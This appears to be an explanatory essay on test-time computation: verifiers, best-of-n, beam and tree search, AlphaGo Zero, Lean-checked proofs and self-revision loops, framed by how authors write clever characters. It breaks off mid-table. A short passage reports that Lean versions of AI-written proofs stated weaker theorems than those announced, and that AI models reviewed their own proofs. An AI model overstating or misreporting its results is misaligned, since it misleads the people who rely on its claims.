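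A judge that only compares answers will also pick one when all of them are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that best-of-n returned an answer it should have rejected more than twice as often with 32 attempts as with 1. They trained a judge on data in which people could also reject every answer. The program then made its attempts in small batches and returned an answer only if it passed a threshold, which cut these failures by 70%. An author who dislikes all eight ideas on the list can similarly reject them and keep thinking.

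Yu and colleagues subtract points from unusual answers. They train a second network to predict how the verifier will represent typical answers internally. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so they lower its score. On the word problems, this raised accuracy after 512 attempts from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder tasks, choosing by the combined score reached only 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the verifier and choosing the most typical answer reached 22.1%, so the verifier's scores were evidently making the choices worse.

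This remedy suits word problems, where a strange answer is usually wrong. It would work less well for choosing what a brilliant character does, because brilliant ideas are also unusual. It would penalize Deep Blue's surprising strong moves as heavily as RandomBlue's blunders.

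## What does searching with a check on each step add?

Best-of-*n* sampling judges only finished answers. If a ten-step attempt goes wrong at the second step, the model still writes the other eight before the judge rejects it, and the next attempt starts from scratch. Verifier-guided search avoids much of this waste by checking partial answers. An author does much the same when testing each step in a detective's reasoning before writing the next.

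### A safe with ten dials

A safe with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. If you can only test a combination by trying the door, a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of opening it. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, you can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 100 tries and 55 on average. Adding an eleventh dial would make the safe ten times as hard to open without the clicks, but would add at most ten tries with them.

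Language models usually save less than this because their guesses are better than random. A model that gets each of ten steps right 68% of the time needs about 47 full attempts on average, or 470 steps, to get all ten right in the same attempt. With a perfect verifier, it could retry each step until it passed and finish in about 15 steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 1.7 million steps without the verifier and 33 with it. Checking each step saves the most when the steps are hard for the model, as long as the model sometimes proposes the right one.

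An unreliable check is much less useful, because its mistakes accumulate over many steps. Suppose each wrong number on the safe also clicks 5% of the time, and you accept the first number that clicks on each dial. You then get each dial right about 80% of the time, but all ten right only 11% of the time. That is still about a billion times better than a blind guess. To do better, a search has to keep some alternatives in case an accepted step is wrong.

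### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at once. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a small model on mathematics problems with a beam of four. At each step, the program sampled up to 12 continuations of each of the four partial solutions. A second model scored the resulting candidates, up to 48 in total, and the program kept the best four.

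The second model is a verifier trained to judge individual steps, called a process reward model. Researchers can train it on many solutions in which people have labeled each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to have a model finish each partial solution several times, then train the verifier to predict how often those attempts reach the right answer.

Judging a step by having a model finish the solution from there measures how well that model does from that point, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a verifier trained this way that gave a very low score to a correct step, which converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. It gave a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The model that finished the solutions may have failed later for other reasons in the first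 case, and recovered from the mistake in the second.

Beam search can also lose a good idea, because the program never returns to a partial answer once it falls out of the top four. The four it keeps may all be versions of the same mistake.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every partial answer it has tried and can return to any of them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind announced in October 2017, used it to choose moves, running many four-stage simulations for each one.

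1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network gives the move and *N* is how often the simulations have tried it.
2. **Expansion.** When the program reaches a position it hasn't examined before, it adds that position's possible moves to the tree.
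3. **Evaluation.** The network examines the new position once. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
4. **Backing up.** The program adds that estimate to the average for every move on the path and increases their counts by one.

A small example shows how this can overrule the network's first choice. Results run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, untried moves start with *Q* = 0, and the bonus is exactly *P*/(1 + *N*). The network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.2, so the first simulation tries A. The resulting position looks slightly bad, at −0.1, which lowers A's total to −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25. That still beats B's 0.2, so the second simulation tries A again, goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, worth −0.5. A's average is now −0.3 and its total is about −0.07, below B's 0.2.

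The third simulation therefore tries B. If B's position is worth 0.3, its total rises to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the next simulations will explore B further. At the end, the program favours the move it tried most often.

The network estimates which moves are worth considering and who is winning. The search works out what follows from each move under the exact rules of Go, and combines many estimates of later positions into a better estimate of the current one. The check on each step is a learned estimate, since nobody can say for certain who is winning in the middle of a game. But the network learned to make that estimate from millions of finished games, where the rules determine the winner.

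### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their finished program with and without search. Without search, it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. The other programs in the tournament had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
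| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody can measure odds that long directly, but the full program would almost always win. During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. The final network was twice as deep, so five seconds of search probably allowed around 10,000 simulations.

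The network alone can't predict the full program's move in every position, as the chess argument for Vinge's principle implies, but it produces those moves when given five seconds and a search procedure.

Search also helped to create the network's unaided ability. AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In each cycle of training, search found better moves than the network's own first choices, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network made the search stronger. After 40 days and 29 million games, many moves that had once required a search took the network only one pass. A network that Silver and colleagues trained to imitate human experts predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but played much worse.

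Later chess networks are very strong without search, and the largest one that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached grandmaster level against people online. Search raised Leela Chess Zero's rating by much less than AlphaGo Zero's, but this doesn't show that search matters less in chess than in Go, because AlphaGo Zero ran many more simulations and the two rating scales aren't comparable.

### AlphaProof and the search for proofs

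In mathematics, unlike in Go, every step can be checked exactly. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses Lean for this. Suppose it is proving that the square of every even number is even. Lean starts with the assumption that *n* is even and the goal of showing that *n*² is even. One step might write *n* as 2*k*, and Lean then returns a new goal, to show that (2*k*)² is even. The next step might rewrite (2*k*)² as 2 × 2*k*², and Lean confirms that the proof is complete. Lean immediately rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules.

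*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof turns this into a tree. Each node is a proof state (what is still to be proved), and each branch is a possible step. A network suggests steps, and a search adapted from DeepMind's game-playing programs selects which to explore. Unlike a move in Go, a step can split a goal into several. For instance, to prove that two statements are equivalent, you have to prove that each implies the other. The search needs only one good step at an ordinary node, but when a goal splits, it has to prove every part.

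Even an exact check of this kind gives less information than the clicking dials. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it brings the proof closer to the goal, so a prover can take valid steps forever without making progress. AlphaProof therefore also needs a learned estimate of which states are promising. A bad estimate wastes time, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

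AlphaProof's training relied on automatically translating many ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, which gave it far more to practise on. On a hard problem, it can also keep training while it works, so that the network adapts to that problem. The extra computation is then used to improve the network as well as to search with it, much as an author might study toxicology for one poisoning scene.

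*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) recounts that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, *Aristotle* (2025) reported gold-medal performance from a system that planned in ordinary language, broke problems into smaller results and searched for Lean proofs of them. An experimental OpenAI model also earned gold-level marks that year, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools, so by then a model could reach that standard without an exact check on each step. Lean still has the advantage that nobody has to read a proof to know that it is valid.

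### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

That advantage matters more when a proof is long and new. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two similar ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For both, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all the products, while the determinant is found by adding some and subtracting the others according to a fixed rule. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9).

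A 3 × 3 table has six products, but a 20 × 20 table has more than two billion billion. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid computing every product. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, meaning that the number of operations it needs grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, the number of rows.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

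exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, where *c* is some positive constant. This is the same as *n* raised to the power *c* (log *n*)^(1/3). The power keeps growing with *n*, so it eventually passes any fixed exponent, such as the 3 in *n*³. It grows very slowly, though. For a table with a million rows, (log *n*)^(1/3) is only about 2.4. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is somewhat weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which leaves a huge gap between what is necessary and what anyone can do.

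Still, both bounds go far beyond earlier ones. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody in more than forty years had proved a bound for the permanent that grows faster than *n*² log *n*. The new bounds hold in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

The result doesn't settle P ≠ NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that an ordinary computer can manipulate individual 0s and 1s in any way, which allows many more possible shortcuts than addition and multiplication do.

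Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. So Lean may not have helped find the main idea. But a 73,000-line translation almost certainly took many rounds of writing a step, having Lean reject it and trying again.

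### What a proof checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the stated definitions and the axioms of mathematics, however long the proof is and whether a person or a model wrote it. Unlike a set of software tests, a valid formal proof covers every case.

Lean's check doesn't show whether a theorem is the one its author meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to make the statement false. A translator who accidentally adds a condition that nothing can meet will get a theorem that is true for the same reason. 新智元 makes the same point about VP ≠ VNP. Lean has checked each of the 73,000 lines, but people still have to compare its theorem with the paper's and look for missing assumptions or altered definitions. To do this, they need only the final statement and every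 definition it depends on, such as what counts as an arithmetic operation and how the size of a calculation grows, rather than the whole proof.

This problem has already come up in practice. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem in OpenAI's Lean proof was weaker than the one the company had announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared the company's Lean proof with the printed one because no mechanical check could. A model that misunderstood a definition when writing the Lean version might well miss the mistake when reviewing it.

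OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean version also limited the claim in ways the original announcement had not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In both cases Lean verified the formal theorem, but the company had announced something broader.

### When the step scores are unreliable

Most problems have no equivalent of Lean, so a search has to rely on learned verifiers. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied how accurate these need to be. In their model, one of *n* candidate steps is right and is better than the others by an amount Δ. Each score includes random noise with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong step benefits from the luckiest noise, and on average it overtakes the right one once *n* exceeds about

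1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

This happens at three candidates if Δ equals σ, at nine if Δ is twice σ, and at 92 if Δ is three times σ. A somewhat better verifier can therefore allow a much wider search.

In Dalal and colleagues' model, choosing by score beats choosing at random even past this point, because the right step is still more likely to get the top score than any single wrong one. The model therefore doesn't quite show that search may hurt beyond this point, as they suggest. Search does worse than no search only if the verifier systematically favours wrong steps, as in over-optimisation.

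They then tested three models with about seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions, using beams of one to four partial answers. With a trained step verifier, a beam of four raised accuracy for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. The weakest model gained the most, rising from 42.3% to 51.2%. When the program instead selected the steps that were most predictable to the model, accuracy didn't change for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. The 5.4-point loss is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance, and the experiment is much better evidence that selecting predictable steps doesn't help than that it lowers accuracy.

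Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, found clearer harm. They tested several methods on five sets of questions, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a larger step verifier trained on mathematics. The token counts below are for the mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Average of all five | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
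| One attempt | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 attempts | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Beam search, scored by whether steps are correct | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, scored by predicted success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Fadeeva and colleagues' method | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search on step correctness generated about 34 times as many tokens as a single attempt. It helped in mathematics, which the verifier had been trained on, but did much worse than a single attempt on science questions, where its accuracy began to fall once the beam was wider than about three.

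Part of the trouble is that a step can be correct without bringing the model any closer to an answer. A model that restates the problem or lists its conditions makes no errors, so it scores well. Scoring each partial answer by its predicted chance of eventual success largely fixed this. Fadeeva and colleagues' own method proposes a next step and accepts it with a probability that depends on both scores, making up to five proposals before settling for one. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. This makes a few overrated steps less likely to lead all five solutions into the same mistake.

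They also added random noise to the verifiers' scores on 100 questions from each of three sets. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. On the science questions, beam search lost considerably more accuracy than their method did.

More elaborate searches don't necessarily solve the problem. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-*n*, which used the verifier only on complete solutions, on 23 mathematics problems. The tree searches used more computation but were no more accurate, because the step scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. The test was small, but it helps explain why the method that worked well in Go doesn't automatically work for reasoning in words. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned to judge positions from millions of games with definite winners,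 all played under the same rules.

An exact check can do part of a learned verifier's job. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this on science problems, using a program to reject any step with wrong arithmetic or mismatched units and a learned verifier to rank the rest. The program can't catch a step that uses an object's initial speed instead of its final speed, because the units match and the arithmetic is correct. The researchers therefore train the learned verifier on mistakes of this kind.

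A system can also use a learned score to choose which complete answers are worth a laborious exact check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, proved that the policy requiring the least effort is to check an answer only if its chance of passing is above a threshold. Suppose an answer takes 1 unit of effort to write and score and 10 to check. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being right, while the others have a 1% chance. Checking every answer would take about 186 units on average to find a correct one, while checking only the high-scoring ones would take 40.

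In practice, nobody knows these chances in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues designed a program that gradually writes more answers and checks the highest-scoring ones. They tested it on problems that the model had answered correctly at least once. It solved all of them with about a third of the work that the best fixed policy needed in mathematics, and less than a fifth in programming.

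## Can a model revise its own drafts as an author does?

Resampling and search discard faulty work and try something else. An author more often keeps the draft and repairs it, as Vinge did when a late chapter needed something that an early one hadn't set up. A program can have a language model do the same by prompting it to write a draft, critique it, and then write a new version with the draft and critique in its prompt. The program repeats the critique and revision until the model finds nothing to fix or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

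*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for having a model revise in a loop, which is that fixing errors in a given solution is presumably easier than writing a perfect one in a single attempt. But the model has to notice the errors before it can fix them, and when the same model writes and critiques, the gap in its knowledge that caused a mistake may also keep it from noticing that mistake.

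### When a critic helps

Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly. The critic rejects wrong answers with probability *r* and right ones with probability *f*. Rewriting repairs a rejected wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a rejected right one with probability *d*. One round then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*rc* − *afd*.

Suppose a critic has *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, and a writer has *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5. If half the first answers are right, a round of revision raises accuracy from 50% to 59.5%. If 95% are right, the same round lowers accuracy to about 91%, because with so few mistakes to fix, the writer spoils more answers than it corrects.

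*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured these effects on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, got 52 right. Three reviewers then examined the same answers, and Flash-Lite had one chance to revise each answer a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Spoiled | Final score |
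|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Flash-Lite caught the most mistakes, but it also rejected over a third of its own right answers. This did little damage only because it kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected. It changed the other three to wrong ones. Its six-point gain could be due to chance, but the 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b almost certainly isn't. The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b helped because it was a different model or because it was better at mathematics. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems, was no use as a reviewer.

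### Early claims and early failures

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularized the loop of drafting, critique and revision. It used one model for all three steps, with no extra training, and reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time, and the critique suggests the faster formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

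Some of the 20-point gain comes from how the researchers counted. In a head-to-head comparison, GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4%, and the researchers counted the difference as a gain of 49 points. Winning about three comparisons in four is still a real improvement. Specific feedback helped most. On a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

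Mathematics was the exception, as revision raised GPT-4's score on grade-school word problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong, yet its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Gains rose above five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much some earlier studies had depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With the correct answers used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on the word problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, it fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round of review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

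They also rechecked a *Self-Refine* task of fitting up to 30 given words into a sentence. The feedback prompt had explained the task better than the original prompt. With a clearer original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) identified the main weakness, which was that models struggled to find logical mistakes, though they could correct them once somebody pointed out where the mistakes were.

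### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error in its own answer even when it can correct the same error in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% in its own answer has a "blind spot" of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open, non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

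Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the examples that teach chat models to answer questions rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Training on about 5,300 examples that did show corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. But the models could recognise the planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

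It is doubtful that a fresh look is enough for a model to revise its own draft well. An author can put a manuscript in a drawer for a month, and a program can start a new session in which the model doesn't see how it produced the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) argued that a new session improves reviewing. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reanalysed the data without one run of doubtful origin, and the advantage almost disappeared. On a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, the new session scored 28.6% and the old one 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

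One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the pair's advantage may reflect the outside model's ability more than its independence.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model checking a wrong solution is more likely to accept it the more closely the solver resembles the checker. But a different model isn't always a better judge. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), using a second model to settle close votes raised accuracy on those questions by 24 points, but swapping the two models' roles lowered it by 11. Different models also share many mistakes. Song cites a comparison in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same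 wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Can training teach a model to revise?

Reasoning models often stop to check their work, but this doesn't always lead to useful revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 tasks in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. A response passed only if it met every item on a checklist averaging about ten items. Over five turns without feedback, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points.

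Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%. When Lee and colleagues showed it the checklist, it reached 75.8%, and when they named the items it had failed, it reached 94.7%. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so some items probably revealed part of the answer. But when models were told about only half of the items, they fixed those and still struggled with the rest, which again suggests that models have more trouble finding faults than fixing them.

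Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models do after first answering a mathematics problem. The models used 17% to 48% of their tokens for further checking, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer. These figures exclude checking before the first answer, which may matter more. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on chains of thought with varying amounts of this further checking. Training with more checking raised accuracy by about four points, almost entirely by improving the first answers.

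Training aimed directly at self-criticism has worked much better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with a model that tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained it to write a proof and then grade it, with a reward of

0.76 × (quality of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

The model received a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it accurately explained the proof's faults, and nothing if it called the proof perfect. Another check lowered the reward when the model invented faults.

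After this training, the model's proofs improved over repeated revisions. For the hardest problems, the system kept the 64 best proofs and wrote up to 512 revisions per round for as many as 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed 64 separate checks by the same model. On the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians confirmed the results. A model can revise its own work well without outside feedback, at least in mathematics, but it first needs training that draws on more reliable judges.

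New information can also make revision useful. *AREX-2* (2026) describes a research agent that gathers evidence, drafts an answer and decides whether to accept it, refine it or start again. Its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions rose from 64.8% with about 47 model calls per question to 84.0% with 143, without being told whether its answers were right. Unlike a model that only rereads its draft, the agent could look for more evidence, as Doyle did when he went out on his bicycle to check a clue.

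### R2-Write

Reasoning before answering helps models much less with writing than with mathematics. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 20.9% to 67.3%. On WritingBench, a set of more than 1,000 writing tasks that another model grades, its score rose only from 71.2 to 71.8.

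To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label five patterns in the chains of thought of several models.

| Pattern | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Answer verification | Checks a calculation, or whether a story is in the first person and under 500 words |
| Backtracking | Notices an error or dead end and changes course, for example by rewriting an ending |
| Subgoal setting | Divides the task into smaller parts |
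| Backward chaining | Works back from the desired result |
| Summarization | Notes what is finished and what remains |

Claude also judged whether each passage had helped. In mathematics, verification and backtracking contributed a lot to correct answers. In writing, the models mostly planned a piece by setting subgoals and then wrote it, rarely checking, reconsidering or revising anything.

That doesn't prove that the missing patterns caused the small gains, so Liu and colleagues tried adding those patterns through training. They reasoned that even if nobody can verify that a story is beautiful, a judge can spot repetition, contradictions and ignored instructions. They created their training examples in four steps.

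1. A writer model drafts a piece. A judge model scores it on general quality and on criteria for that particular task, and lists its faults.
2. The writer restates the judge's comments as its own second thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and proposes fixes.
3. The writer revises the piece. The program keeps the revision only if the judge's score goes up, and allows about three rounds.
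4. The finished example has the first draft and the useful second thoughts in the chain of thought, followed by the final version.

Liu and colleagues used 3,000 training examples, chosen from tasks where an existing model's output fell furthest short of a reference piece. A model trained on these examples learns to generate the objections a judge would raise, without a judge present.

They then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000 tasks. A judge compared each finished piece with a reference, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each second thought scored +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable fix and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it scored −1. Unless the piece lost, the total reward was

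0.25 × (score for the piece) + 0.75 × (average score for the second thoughts).

Taken literally, the formula oddly gives a lower score to a piece that beats the reference after only useless second thoughts (−0.5) than to one that loses (0). But it does discourage padding, and chains of thought were about 20% shorter than when the reward depended only on the piece.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
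|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.8 |
| Final versions only, without the second thoughts | 76.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 78.4 |
| Imitating a larger reasoning model | 78.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| R2-Write examples | 80.7 |
| R2-Write examples, then reinforcement learning on the piece alone | 82.2 |
| Full R2-Write method | 83.8 |

The full method raised the small model's score by 12 points, putting it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.2) but behind GPT-5 (85.9). Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by more than eight points without the new examples, so the second thoughts in those examples probably account for about four. The method also improved research reports and translations but had little effect on mathematics.

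Kang and colleagues' results suggest that practice at revision may have taught the model to write better first drafts, which could explain part of the gain. Scores for finished pieces can't show how much of the gain came from better first drafts and how much from better revisions.

The evidence also relies heavily on models judging other models, since models wrote the criteria, set the rewards and marked the tests. Three human experts agreed with the judges in about 90% of the cases they checked, but they were reviewing the judges' verdicts, and it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach the same one independently.

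WritingBench also covers business and legal writing, so its results are weak evidence about whether a fictional detective would become cleverer. In WritingBench pieces where R2-Write had done better than ordinary training, about 70% of the useful revisions improved qualities such as clarity and depth. Only 20% corrected facts or logic, which is the kind of revision a detective's deductions mostly depend on.

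### How the author's advantages compare with the model's

| | Author | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The author, who can start from the solution | Whoever writes the prompt, unless they leave the plot to the model |
| Can earlier text change? | Yes, until publication | Not while writing straight through, but a revision loop can change anything |
| Is the judge independent of the writer? | Not when the author rereads alone, but editors and experts can help | Often not, though a person, a proof checker or a different model can judge |
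| Does the writer learn during the work? | Yes, and can use it in the next book | It can use notes in its prompt, but its parameters usually stay the same |
| Do errors repeat across drafts? | Yes, when the author doesn't know there is anything to look up | Yes, and different models often share them |
| What does more effort cost? | Months or years of a person's life | Computation, which can run in parallel |

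The machine methods give a model several of an author's advantages. A chain of thought gives it something like the days Wells spent on his hacker's idea. Best-of-*n* sampling is like listing eight ideas and using the best. Verifier-guided search is like testing each step of a deduction before writing the next. A revision loop lets the model go back and plant a clue earlier in the draft.

*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing app that makes such changes easy. The app keeps a plan of the scenes alongside the script. A writer can edit the plan, for example to make a character vanish in scene four, and have the app rewrite the text. Its more advanced modes also generate several versions, have a model list their strengths and weaknesses, and pick one.

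A model needs no special method to choose its own problem. When it plans a whole story, it can start from the solution, as an author can. It loses this advantage when someone else sets the problem, as in a benchmark or a live conversation.

Good editors are harder to replace with models. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, note that models' comments on stories are often generic and miss the most serious problem, and they trained a critic that did better. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model edited another's stories, and most of the improvement came in the first revision. Some stories reached nearly perfect scores within two or three rounds, so the scores could hardly show any further improvement.

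Fabula's automatic judge agreed fairly well with people about which of two screenplays was better. Yet professional writers who tried the app often found its writing generic, and some wanted more surprises. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a judge designed to reduce inconsistencies might also remove the oddities that experienced writers build on.

One solution is for people to criticise drafts and models to rewrite them. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for detailed video descriptions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. Trained experts pointed out errors and omissions in a model's description and explained how to fix them, and the model wrote the new version. The critiques were also useful for training, provided they were accurate, complete and specific about the fix.

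Models have an advantage over authors in that a program can start a hundred attempts independently, while an author remembers earlier ideas when coming up with new ones. The attempts may still share the same gaps in knowledge. Extra review is also cheap by human standards. In Tanveer's experiment, the two useful reviewers each used roughly 25,000 extra tokens for every additional correct answer.

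Of an author's advantages, lasting learning is the one that machines match least. An author who studies poisons for one novel still knows about them when writing the next. A model can use the same material in a draft, but it keeps nothing once the material is no longer in its prompt, unless someone trains it further. AlphaProof does train while it works on a hard problem, but it can use Lean to check exactly which proofs succeed. There is no such check for a novelist's drafts, so it is much less clear what a model should learn from them.

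## Does extra computation produce better fictional minds?

Extra computation helps most with problems that have definite answers, such as proofs and chess moves. Stories have no correct answer to check against. R2-Write raised a small model's writing scores, but other models assigned those scores. People have to read a model's stories to find out whether reasoning first makes its characters more convincing.

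### Sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning did improve the psychological depth of stories. The researchers collected 20 premises, 15 from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request and five from a website for writers. In one premise, a robot has killed a human, against its rules, and insists that the victim was not human. Each pair of stories came from a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model made by the same company, which each wrote about 500 words on the same premise.

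Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose the story they preferred overall and the one that did better on each of five qualities from an existing scale of psychological depth, with no ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of votes for the reasoning model.

| | GPT-5 over GPT-4o | GPT-5 with more reasoning over GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 |
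|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60.0% | 62.9% | 42.9% |
| Authenticity | 55.7% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Empathy | 68.6% | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| Engagement | 58.6% | 65.0% | 39.3% |
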